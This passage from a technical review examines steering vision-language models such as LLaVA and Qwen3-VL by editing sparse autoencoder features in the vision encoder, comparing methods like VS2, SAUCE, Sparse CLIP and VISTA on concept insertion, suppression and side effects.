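This improves accuracy over a simpler version, in which Chatzoudis and colleagues multiplied the active features by 1.5 and gave CLIP the resulting reconstruction. The simpler version raised accuracy to 62.7% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it to 39.5% on Tiny ImageNet, while VS2 raised it to 64.5% and 58.1%, respectively. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the simpler version lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 49.4%, and VS2 raised it to 52.7%.

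For a change to one feature, the difference between two reconstructions is exactly (α − aₖ)dₖ, with no error in it. VS2 changes every active feature at once, and some error returns because those features describe the vector imperfectly. Since Da equals x − b + e, the steered vector before rescaling is

x′ = x + κ(x − b) + κe, with κ = λ(γ − 1)

The vector b is close to the average over all images, so VS2 exaggerates whatever sets an image apart from the average. The best settings on CIFAR-100 were λ = 2.1 and γ = 1.5, which give κ = 1.05. The error then enters at slightly more than full size, but x − b grows to 2.05 times its size, so relative to the image's own content, the error is about half as large as in a plain reconstruction.

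The size of the error can also help predict when an edit will do harm. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on the three collections together and divided its error on each by the total variation in that collection. The ratio was about 0.21 for CIFAR-100 and 0.44 for Tiny ImageNet, where VS2 raised accuracy by 3.6 and 3.1 points. For the birds it was 1.93, which is worse than guessing the average vector every time, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. On photographs of aircraft, which this SAE was not trained on, VS2 lowered accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. Skipping the edit whenever an image's error exceeded a threshold restored accuracy to 24.9%. Someone applying an SAE trained on ImageNet to scanned forms could make the same check before trusting its features.

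Chatzoudis and colleagues argue that a larger obstacle is knowing which features to change. An SAE learns the features that help most in rebuilding vectors, and these may describe a background or texture irrelevant to the task. They tested this by retrieving similar images for each picture and strengthening the features typical of images in the same class. Using the retrieved images' true labels, they raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 82.0%. But the same method with plain CLIP vectors and no SAE reached 81.9%, so most of the gain came from the retrieved images and their labels.

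All of these results concern CLIP's own classification, so the amount of distortion in LLaVA's text could be quite different.

### Scoring how focused a feature is

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, who carried out the LLaVA experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, wanted features that each stand for one thing. Their monosemanticity score is the measure of clarity on which they compared layers and dictionary sizes. DINOv2 turns each image n into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m. The activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving ãₙ. The score for a feature is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

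MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but the scores near 1 that it reports are only possible with the weighted average that its text describes.)

Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two show koalas and have a similarity of 0.9, while the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008) / 0.98, or about 0.75. An unweighted average would be only 0.37, because it would count the third image as much as the others even though it barely activates the feature.

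People mostly agree with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the top images of two features or neurons and asked which set looked more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

Almost all of CLIP's own neurons score about 0.01, while the best SAE features reach 1.00. This gap probably exaggerates the SAE's advantage. A neuron is active to some degree on nearly every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of random pairs, whatever it responds to. The average SAE feature also scores far below the best one, with a mean of 0.18 at LLaVA's layer in the widest dictionary of the type used for steering.

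Like a clear label, a high score doesn't guarantee that turning the feature up will change the answer.

### Inserting and suppressing concepts in LLaVA

Pach and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features to steer LLaVA-1.5-7B, clamping one feature at a time at every patch. In the best-known example, they gave the model a white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem." Without an edit, LLaVA wrote a love poem that mentioned the colour white. They then raised feature 39, whose top images show pencils. As the strength increased, the poem gradually took on attributes of pencils, until it was only about pencils and no longer met the request for a love poem.

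Negative values of α had the opposite effect. LLaVA initially named everything in a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. As Pach and colleagues lowered the knife feature, LLaVA described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still mentioned the board and strawberries. With a photograph of a laptop and a pencil holder, it described the laptop as a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it too. Poor reconstruction could also make an object disappear, but it wouldn't get worse as α falls, so the gradual change suggests that the feature is responsible. These are selected examples, and an independent comparison, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that this method often removed an object but added invented details.

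In the larger test, Pach and colleagues again gave LLaVA a white image and asked, "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." They clamped each of the first 1,000 features to 100, one at a time, and used CLIP to measure the similarity between LLaVA's word and the 16 images that activate the feature most. In a second version, they steered 10 features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For reference, they calculated the similarity of photographs to their correct class names and to random class names.

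| | White image | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random class name (lower bound) | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| LLaVA's word without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| LLaVA's word with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Correct class name (upper bound) | 0.283 | 0.283 |

Steering raised the average word's score from 0.212 to 0.259, an increase of about 22% over the unsteered score. This rise covers about 48% of the range between the bounds (0.185 to 0.283), taking the average word from 28% of the way up the range to 76%. On the photographs, where the edit competed with a real subject, the rise was slightly larger and covered 53% of the range. Pach and colleagues describe the 22% as an improvement relative to the range between the bounds, which understates the effect.

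Reconstruction error is unlikely to explain these results. Every run uses the same white image, so the error is also the same and couldn't move the answer toward pencils for one feature and shipwrecks for another.

The average doesn't show how many features worked. With a standard deviation of 0.036 around the steered score, some features probably had little effect and others produced nearly the right word. The first 1,000 features are also an unusual sample, because this was a Matryoshka SAE. Its first 4,096 features are trained to reconstruct the vector on their own, so they tend to cover broad and common content. Pach and colleagues saw the same pattern in another Matryoshka SAE, trained on photographs of plants and animals, where the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the first group of features to 0.24 in the last. The pencil feature is also among the first 4,096, and steering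 may work differently for the more specialized features that make up most of the dictionary.

### Suppressing sixty concepts

In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested suppression more broadly. They wanted a model to stop mentioning a chosen concept, such as for privacy or copyright reasons, while still describing everything else. The concepts were 20 kinds of object, 10 sports, 10 colours, 10 emotions and 10 materials. They used two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, and trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of each model's vision encoder.

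To find the features for a concept c, they used 200 pictures that contain it and compared them with pictures that don't. Let μᵢ(c) be the average activation of feature i on the first set and μᵢ(not c) its average on the second. The score of the feature is

Sᵢ = μᵢ(c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(c) − μᵢ(not c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(not c)

Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation on that set of pictures, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. A feature with 5% of the activation on pictures of fish and 0.4% on the others scores 0.046. Using shares keeps a feature from scoring highly just because pictures of fish produce more activation overall. Li and colleagues took the features with the highest scores and multiplied their activations by −0.5 whenever the model ran, which moves the vector by −1.5aₖdₖ for each feature.

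They compared this with four methods that change the model's weights. The strongest overall was preference optimization, which trains the model to refuse questions about the concept while keeping its other answers. The first two columns of results below show how often a description left out the concept and how often the model denied the concept when asked directly. The next two show how well the model still recognized other concepts from the same group (such as other colours) and from different groups. MME is a general test of vision-language models. All figures are percentages.

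| Model and concepts | Method | Left out of description | Denied when asked | Same group kept | Other groups kept | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, objects and sports | SAUCE | 86.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| | Preference optimization | 74.6 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA, colours, emotions, materials | SAUCE | 83.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| | Preference optimization | 61.3 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
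| Llama, objects and sports | SAUCE | 93.8 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| | Preference optimization | 78.0 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 91.4 |
| Llama, colours, emotions, materials | SAUCE | 86.3 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 90.7 |
| | Preference optimization | 62.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 93.1 |

SAUCE suppressed concepts 18 percentage points more often than the best weight-changing method in each case, averaged over both models and both kinds of concept. It was better at preserving other concepts from the same group. On concepts from other groups and on MME, it roughly matched preference optimization and was sometimes slightly behind. Suppressing several concepts at once did not reduce LLaVA's overall performance on objects and sports, and reduced it by less than 5% on the more abstract concepts.

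The comparison has no row for the unedited model or for an unedited pass through the SAE. LLaVA may well call a langur a monkey without any edit, and its description would then count as a success. This applies to every method, so the ranking is fairly reliable, but the absolute success rates probably overstate the edit's effect.

Suppression also tends to replace the concept with another one. With "bird" suppressed, LLaVA described a red-headed bird on a branch as a large red and black cat. In other descriptions, green leaves became yellow, a wooden boat became plastic, and a volleyball player appeared with a tennis ball. The forbidden word stays out of the text, but a user who sees only the text can't tell that it is wrong. The weight-changing methods often produced refusals, which are less useful but don't mislead the user.

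Li and colleagues also tested two of what they call adversarial attacks, translating the questions into Chinese and, separately, rounding the model's weights to 4 bits. Both can bring back knowledge that a model was trained to suppress. The rate at which the model denied the concept fell by about 5% with SAUCE and two of the weight-changing methods, and by more than 10% with the other two, including preference optimization. These tests are mild, because translating a question cannot affect an edit in the encoder and nobody tried to find an image that would get past the edit. SAUCE also leaves the concept in the weights, so anyone who can remove the SAE can restore the original model.

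### When a strong edit corrupts the text

None of these experiments measures how often a strong edit breaks the text. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did so in *Sparse CLIP*, on 50,000 ImageNet images. They trained a version of CLIP whose output is 55,296 non-negative numbers. Fewer than 1% of these are active for a given image, so each number can serve as a feature, with no SAE and no reconstruction error. This encoder and an ordinary one of the same design both averaged 75.1% on six image-classification tests.

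Qin and colleagues joined this encoder to Llama 3.1 8B through a two-layer projector, and trained the projector and then the language model on its output. To find the features for a label, they gave the label to CLIP's text encoder, which shares the same features, and took the most active ones. For each image, they set the correct label's features to zero and raised those of another, randomly chosen label to a fixed strength. They then asked the model for the image's main subject and compared the meaning of its answer with both labels.

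On average, the answers moved away from the correct label and toward the new one, and changing more features moved them further from the correct label. But abnormally long answers, which Qin and colleagues counted as a sign of corruption, also became more common. At high strengths, their frequency rose sharply with the number of features changed, and the answers also moved away from the new label. Qin and colleagues chose a strength of 2.0 and changed only one or two features. Counting long answers misses short but senseless text, so the true rate of corruption may be higher.

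A likely reason is that a strong edit produces vectors unlike any the language model was trained on. In the two-number example above, clamping to 10 turned a vector of length 2.2 into one of length 11.6. Rescaling it to its old length, as VS2 does, would avoid that problem but shrink the rest of the vector to about a fifth of its size. The poem about pencils may have left out love for a similar reason, because one feature took up so much of every patch vector.

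The figure of 2.0 doesn't carry over to LLaVA. Qin and colleagues trained their encoder to be sparse and trained their language model on its output, whereas LLaVA combines an ordinary CLIP with a language model that was never trained on an SAE's output. Someone using the "bathroom" feature there would have to find the range by trial. A sensible start is to add the feature to the original vectors, which avoids reconstruction error, at a small fraction of its highest activation on ordinary images. They could then raise the strength step by step, testing several pictures and more than one question, and keep the lowest value at which the answers reliably mention a bathroom.

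## Checking that only the intended thing changed

Suppose someone turns up the "bathroom" feature while LLaVA processes a photograph of a dog in a park, and LLaVA then mentions a bathroom. The edit may have added a bathroom and left the rest of the scene alone, but it may also have removed the dog and the park, or damaged the patch vectors so badly that the answer was a guess. The one-word answers that Pach and colleagues collected could look the same in all three cases, so a changed answer is weak evidence of control.

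### What to check

The simplest check is whether the model's description mentions the target concept, or stops mentioning it after a removal. But models also guess objects from context. A model may report a car on an empty road, so removing the car's features can seem to have failed even when it worked. To exclude such cases, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, covered each object with noise and kept only the photographs in which the model named the object before but not after.

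The edit should also leave the rest of the scene unchanged. One way to test this is to ask the model about things the edit should not affect. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. They made the model call a dog a cat by adding a direction to the visual tokens inside the language model. It still reported the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials.

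Any new details should be true of the image. Checking this requires comparing the edited description with both the image and the old description, since the edited one may mention a fence that is in the image but that the old one left out.

The effect should depend on the direction of the edit, not only its size. Any large enough change to the patch vectors will alter the text, so the usual control is to add a random direction of the same length at the same positions. Lee and colleagues scaled every direction to 20% of the average length of the vectors they were changing. Their "cat" direction made "cat" more likely than "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 trials, while random directions changed at most one. The difference between the average vectors for cats and dogs, a more demanding control, did no better than the random directions. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question instead of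 the image changed no answers. For edits to part of an image, a similar control is to change an equal number of randomly chosen positions, as *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) does when it blanks out objects in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

Finally, scores on general benchmarks should stay about the same with the edit switched on. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports only a slight loss of accuracy on three such tests after replacing all of a model's image-token vectors with SAE reconstructions. But an edit can do a lot of damage and still lower accuracy only slightly if the model doesn't need the image for most of the questions. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% with the pictures and 63.6% without them. An edit that erased all the visual information from the encoder might therefore lower the score by only about eight points. The score without images should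 be reported next to the scores with the edit on and off.

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compared 60 SAEs on five vision encoders and found that an SAE's reconstruction error was a poor guide to how well it preserved performance on other tasks, so measuring that error can't replace running benchmarks on those tasks. Running the benchmarks at several steering strengths also helps, because it shows how much accuracy the model loses as the effect grows. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) plots this for language models, measuring the effect by how strongly the text expresses the concept.

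### One hundred edited photographs

Kravets and colleagues checked both the target and new details in one test of encoder edits. They took 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with marked objects, and chose objects that covered 2% to 30% of the picture. For each photograph, they tried to remove the object from the model's description and, separately, to replace it with another kind of object.

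A language model then scored each edited description from 0 to 2. It gave 0 if the edit failed, which for a replacement includes mentioning both the old and the new object. It gave 1 if the edit worked but the description contained invented details, and 2 if the edit worked and any details it added to the original description were in the photograph.

The first four rows below use the method of Pach and colleagues. The last uses PatchSAE, from *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024). Both are used here to edit CLIP's output. The three counts are clean successes, successes with invented details, and failures.

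| Edit | Removal | Mean score | Replacement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| Object's patches only | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| All patches, remove then insert | – | – | 0 / 1 / 99 | 0.01 |
| Object's patches, remove then insert | – | – | 22 / 2 / 76 | 0.46 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |

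Editing every patch removed the object in 95 of 100 photographs, but only 11 of those descriptions were free of invented details. The mean score for this row is

(2 × 11 + 1 × 84 + 0 × 5) / 100 = 1.06

About four-fifths of the score comes from descriptions that contain something false. Limiting the edit to the object's patches lowers the mean to 0.71 but more than doubles the number of clean removals, from 11 to 24. The local edit is probably the better choice when only the intended thing should change, even though it fails more than half the time. For replacement, PatchSAE had the best mean and the most clean results, but it still failed in about a third of the photographs.

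Even the clean results may include some damage, because the judge penalized invented details but not missing ones. A description that went from "a cat on a couch with a pillow" to "a couch" would score 2. The comparison also lacks controls that use random directions or an unedited pass through the SAE, so it can't show how many of the invented details come from the chosen feature rather than from disturbing the vectors at all.

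### Whether CLIP's patch vectors stay local

Kravets and colleagues attribute the poor results of local edits to CLIP, which was trained on whole pictures and captions. That training did little to keep information about the cat in the patches that show the cat. If the information is spread across the picture, editing only the cat's patches misses much of it, and editing every patch disturbs everything else.

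The localization test used 380 COCO photographs and SAEs trained on the language model's text. At each layer of the language model, the researchers took the three features with the highest activations on the visual tokens and noted which token activated each one most. Another language model discarded features whose labels didn't match an object in the picture. The localization score is the share of the remaining cases in which the token came from inside the object's bounding box. With Google's Gemma-2-2B as the language model, CLIP scored 0.201 and DINOv2 scored 0.927. I-JEPA, an encoder that learned by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of an image, scored 0.702. A large object's box can easily cover a fifth of a picture, so CLIP's score may be little better than chance.

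The score also depends on the language model, though. With the larger Gemma-2-9B, CLIP's score rose to 0.642, although the encoder was the same and frozen. At least some of the local information that seemed to be missing must have been in CLIP's patch vectors.

Other evidence that CLIP isn't local is also limited. *Where To Look?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.062 between how much individual tokens affect the output and how far they overlap the object, across 100 samples with CLIP. *LoCo* (2026) identifies CLIP's last block as a major source of mixing between regions, but LLaVA takes its vectors from before that block.

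Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, got quite different results when they blanked out whole objects. They replaced the visual tokens at an object's position with an average token. The share of objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named fell from 58.1% to 19.4%, but only to 56.6% when they blanked an equal number of random tokens instead. InternVL3.5's share fell from 83.3% to 33.2%, and random blanking again made almost no difference. The projectors in these models don't mix distant parts of the image, so the information must already have been near the object when it left the encoder.

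Information about an object spills over a little into the surrounding image tokens. When Neo and colleagues blanked only the object's own tokens in LLaVA-1.5, 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned the object no longer did. When they also blanked the tokens immediately around it, for an average of 33 blanked tokens out of 576, the figure was 72%. An edit that stops exactly at the object's edge may therefore leave enough information for the model to recognize the object.

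The outlier patches that Ro and colleagues studied could explain why the localization score is so low. These patches summarize the scene but often lie in plain background, and a measure that picks the most active token for each feature may repeatedly select them. Kravets and colleagues found that about five different tokens per image gave the highest activations across all layers with CLIP, and about nine with DINOv2. But when Neo and colleagues blanked the tokens with the largest vectors, only 5% of the descriptions lost the object, so LLaVA doesn't seem to depend on those tokens to name objects.

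Poor locality therefore explains at most part of why local edits fail. Another likely reason is that the SAE edit changes only one feature, while blanking a token removes everything in it. A dog's patches may also contain features for fur, ears and a particular breed, and the language model can still infer from those that there is a dog.

Local edits are worth improving because they can convey position, which a clamp on every patch cannot. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied an object's tokens into the area around it, the model's predicted bounding box grew to match.

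### VISTA, an alternative inside the language model

The method that Kravets and colleagues propose, VISTA, doesn't edit the encoder's output. It retrains the projector and then edits the visual tokens inside the language model, so it needs more access than the methods in the table above. The encoder and the language model both stay frozen. The training loss is

L = L_text + (1/|M|) Σ_{l∈M} ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖²

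L_text is the usual loss for predicting the answer, e_l is a visual token's vector at layer l of the language model, and M is the set of the first five layers. SAE_l is an existing autoencoder trained on text at layer l. The second term pushes the projector to produce visual tokens that can be described with text features, which already have labels. To turn a cat into a dog, VISTA adds the text feature for "dog" to the tokens where the cat is, and to remove the cat, it subtracts the feature for "cat".

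With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, 47 removals were clean, 49 had invented details and 4 failed, for a mean score of 1.43. Replacement gave 59 clean results, 28 with invented details and 13 failures, for a mean score of 1.46. These scores are 35% and 47% higher than the best encoder-only means. In one example of invented details, removing a cat from a couch produced a person with a red scarf sitting there instead. Kravets and colleagues suggest that subtraction leaves a gap that the language model fills with something plausible.

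They also ran VISTA with each combination of three encoders and three language models. The table is in order of localization score.

| Encoder | Language model | Localization | Removal mean | Replacement mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.261 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
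| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| I-JEPA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.770 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| DINOv2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.913 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

Replacement improves almost in step with localization, which supports the idea that local edits need local vectors. But both measures use the same text features, so a projector that matches those features poorly would lower both scores.

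VISTA's advantage is also harder to interpret because the headline comparison changes both the encoder and the method. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, VISTA scored 0.40 and 0.18, well below the 1.06 and 0.65 from editing all of CLIP's patches. When Kravets and colleagues used DINOv2 but trained its projector without the SAE term, the same edits scored only 0.22 and 0.06. So the best results need both DINOv2 and the new projector. The missing test is an encoder-only edit on DINOv2. If that edit were also much cleaner than on CLIP, someone who can edit only the encoder could get part of the benefit by choosing a model with a different encoder.

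Retraining has mixed effects on benchmark accuracy. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 43.5% to 42.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 41.0% to 51.6%. These figures compare the models before any edit, so the effect of the edits themselves on accuracy is unknown.

### How far to trust the comparison

With one hundred photographs, we can detect only large differences. A count of 11 is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, and a count of 24 with about 17% to 33%. VISTA's lead over PatchSAE in clean replacements, 59 to 34, is too large to be due to chance, but we can't conclude anything from the difference between mean replacement scores of 0.65 and 0.60.

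The judge is a bigger concern. The appendix names Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for several other measurements but doesn't identify the model that scored the steering, and the paper reports no human check of those scores. Deciding whether a detail is in a photograph is harder than looking for a word, and the difference between a 1 and a 2 depends mostly on that decision. A manual check would have taken little work. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), which steers a later LLaVA through CLIP features, compared its judge with manual labels on 30 captions in each phase of the study and found at least 95% agreement.

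Gemma-2-2B is also a small language model, and it makes mistakes even without an edit. With CLIP as its encoder, it said a cat on a couch was sitting on "a red and white striped curtain". Some of the details it invented after an edit could be errors of the same kind. VISTA's scores with DINOv2 changed little when the language model was larger, but the comparison doesn't include the encoder-only methods on the larger models.

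It is unclear which language model the encoder-only methods used. The caption of the results table lists Gemma-2-2B, but the implementation appendix doesn't name a language model for these methods. Pach and colleagues had used LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model is Vicuna. If Kravets and colleagues moved the method to Gemma, both the projector and the language model changed, and the best steering strength probably changed too. The appendix gives a steering coefficient of 10 for VISTA and no settings for the other methods. Steering too strongly would produce the pattern in the first row of the results, where the object is nearly always gone and false details are nearly always present.

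Kravets and colleagues also describe the SAE of Pach and colleagues as trained on CLIP's whole-image vectors, but the one Pach and colleagues used for steering was trained on patch vectors. If the comparison did use a whole-image SAE, it tested a weaker version of the method. PatchSAE was built to explain CLIP's classifications. Kravets and colleagues adapted it for steering, and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

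I would not read much into the 35% and 47% for these reasons.

The finding that whole-image edits remove objects but add false details is better supported, because it appeared in 84 cases in 100 and the suppression examples from SAUCE failed in a similar way.

### A larger test on Qwen3-VL

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, later ran a larger test on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with an SAE at block 23 of its vision encoder. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which groups related features such as "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle", and then steered all the features in a group together. They chose ten groups and 100 COCO photographs for each, and four language models judged every description. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

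| Edit | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Random concept | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Best single feature | 59.9 | 34.1 |
| Whole group | 71.0 | 40.1 |

For insertion, steering a random concept had no more effect than not steering at all, so the effect depends on which features change. For suppression, steering a random concept made the target disappear in about one case in eight. Passing the vectors through the SAE may by itself remove some objects. If so, only about 28 of the 40 points of suppression would be due to the chosen features.

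The four judges disagreed about the same texts. Without any steering, Claude Opus 4.8 found the target concept in 4.7% of the descriptions and Nemotron-30B in 17.1%. All four ranked the whole group of features above the best single feature, so the order of the methods is more reliable than any one percentage.

These rates measure only the target concept, so a description with an invented fence would still count as a success. Suppressing a concept through the encoder is harder in this model than inserting one, and the concept still appears in about 60% of suppression cases. One possible reason is that an edit at block 23 comes too late to change what Qwen3-VL takes from earlier encoder layers.

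## What encoder edits cannot make the language model do

An encoder edit can change what a model reports seeing, for example by putting a bathroom into LLaVA's answer or taking a knife out of it. Pach, Li, Kravets, Qin and Zhao, each with colleagues, measured which concepts appeared in the text after an edit, and showed that edits can change the objects, colours, materials and emotions that a model mentions. None of them tried to change how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a request, flatters a user who is wrong, or abstains (says that it can't answer instead of guessing). The closest case is the poem about pencils, where a strong edit had the side effect of making LLaVA stop following the user's request.

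An edit can still change behaviour indirectly when that behaviour depends on what is in the picture. If an edit removes a dog and the user asks about its breed, the model may well reply that there is no dog. A model trained not to discuss weapons might refuse to describe a kitchen if an edit puts a gun in it. In both cases the edit supplies false evidence, and the language model's training determines the response.

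An encoder edit also applies to every question, although the same photograph can contain the answer to one question and not another. The edit might make a model more hesitant about everything, but it can't make the model hesitate only on questions the photograph doesn't answer.

### The limit for one attention head

In a model like LLaVA, information passes from visual tokens to words only through attention. Each layer of the language model has several parallel attention heads. At the position about to produce the next word, a head gives every token j a positive raw weight wⱼ based on how well the token matches that position. It then averages the tokens' value vectors vⱼ in proportion to those weights.

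Let W_T be the sum of the raw weights of the text tokens and W_I the sum for the image tokens. Let o_T be the weighted average of the text tokens' value vectors alone, and o_I the same for the image tokens. The head's output is then

o = (W_T o_T + W_I o_I) / (W_T + W_I) = (1 − ρ) o_T + ρ o_I, with ρ = W_I / (W_T + W_I)

Suppose two text tokens have raw weights of 2 and 1, so W_T = 3, and the image tokens together have a weight of 1. The image's share ρ is 25%, and the two text tokens get 50% and 25%. If o_T is (4, 0) and o_I is (0, 4), the output is (3, 1).

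An edit to the image tokens can change this output by changing what they contribute or by making them match the query better. For example, turning o_I into (0, −4) makes the output (3, −1). If a better match instead raises the image weight to 9, ρ rises to 75% and the original output becomes (1, 3). The text tokens then get only about 17% and 8% of the attention, but the first still gets twice as much as the second. No edit to the image can make this head attend more to the second word than to the first.

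This holds exactly in the first layer, where the words' vectors don't yet contain anything from the image. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives the same limit for prefix-tuning and confirms it in the first layer of LLaMA. Prefix-tuning adapts a frozen language model by placing trained vectors before the text at every layer.

A prefix of one vector can push an attention head's output only toward one fixed vector, regardless of the text. More vectors allow more directions, and LLaVA has 576 visual tokens while each head in Vicuna-7B outputs only 128 numbers, so the number of directions is hardly a constraint. But Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of this freedom. The division of attention among the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs.

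### What many layers add

The words' vectors contain information from the image after the first layer, so the image can affect how words attend to each other in the second. Let αᵢ be the share of attention that word i gave to a one-vector prefix in the first layer, μ the prefix's contribution, and tᵢ the word's output without the prefix. Its new output is αᵢμ + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ. Ignoring everything between the two attention layers, the second layer's score for how well words i and j match, before it becomes a raw weight, is proportional to

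(1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ

H is the matrix the head uses to compare two vectors. The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second term compares word j with the prefix, so it can raise or lower the attention word j gets. An image can therefore change which words matter in later layers, but it can't give the head a new way of comparing two words, because H changes only when the weights do.

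Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One, with a single layer and a single attention head, sorted ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix got 0%. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without being told which one was wanted. A prefix could select any of the four, with 90% to 98% accuracy.

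A deeper model still had this limit. With a prefix of ten vectors, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could sort digits and then add one to each with 93% accuracy, which combines two skills it already had. But it was only 1% accurate at counting how often each digit occurs, although a transformer with two layers and two heads is enough for that.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion using probability theory. They treat a prompt as evidence about which training task the model is facing, and show that for some target tasks no prompt is enough, so the weights have to change.

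A chat model can already refuse, flatter and abstain. These behaviours are more like the four tasks that a prefix could select than the counting task it couldn't learn, so the theory doesn't rule out triggering them through visual tokens. Adversarial images computed through the whole model do change behaviour, but finding an encoder feature that has this effect is harder. CLIP's features mostly represent things in pictures, so there is little reason to expect one for "decline to answer".

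LLaVA's visual tokens are also weaker than a prefix in that they enter only at the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) found that performance dropped significantly when only the input vectors were trained. The projector further limits which input vectors are possible.

Even so, input vectors can produce text that ordinary words can't. Petrov and colleagues started LLaMA-7B from each of its 32,000 vocabulary tokens and got 24,426 different completions. They then replaced the token with a continuous vector and, by varying it, found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively. This shows that vectors can produce a wider range of output, but not that someone could choose a sentence in advance and find a vector that produces it.

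The limits on prefixes are compatible with a later theorem by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024). In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, they prove that prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. This is possible because a long prefix can compute the approximation itself. The head divides each word's attention among the prefix vectors according to how well they match the word, so the term o_I becomes a function of the word, much as a lookup table returns a different entry for each key. The head still compares words with each other, but the words' contribution to its output can become negligible.

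By the theorem, a suitable prefix exists, and Petrov and colleagues give bounds on the length it needs for a given precision. Nothing guarantees that 576 positions are enough for a useful function in Vicuna, that LLaVA's projector can produce the necessary vectors, or that anyone could find them. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that some transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, but this implies little about a particular model that is already trained.

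### Visual information that the language model leaves unused

An edit can also fail because the language model makes poor use of what it receives. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders on six tasks that depend on vision. In one, the model has to pick which of four points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. The encoders' vectors contained the information needed, but the full models often did no better than chance (25% with four options). Their choices also resembled those they made without the image.

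Fu and colleagues read the visual vectors directly at each layer of the language model and got about the same accuracy as from the encoder, so the information was not lost on the way. Training a prefix helped somewhat but did not close the gap. They place the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret visual vectors. For tasks like these, even a perfect edit to the encoder's output could leave the answer at chance.

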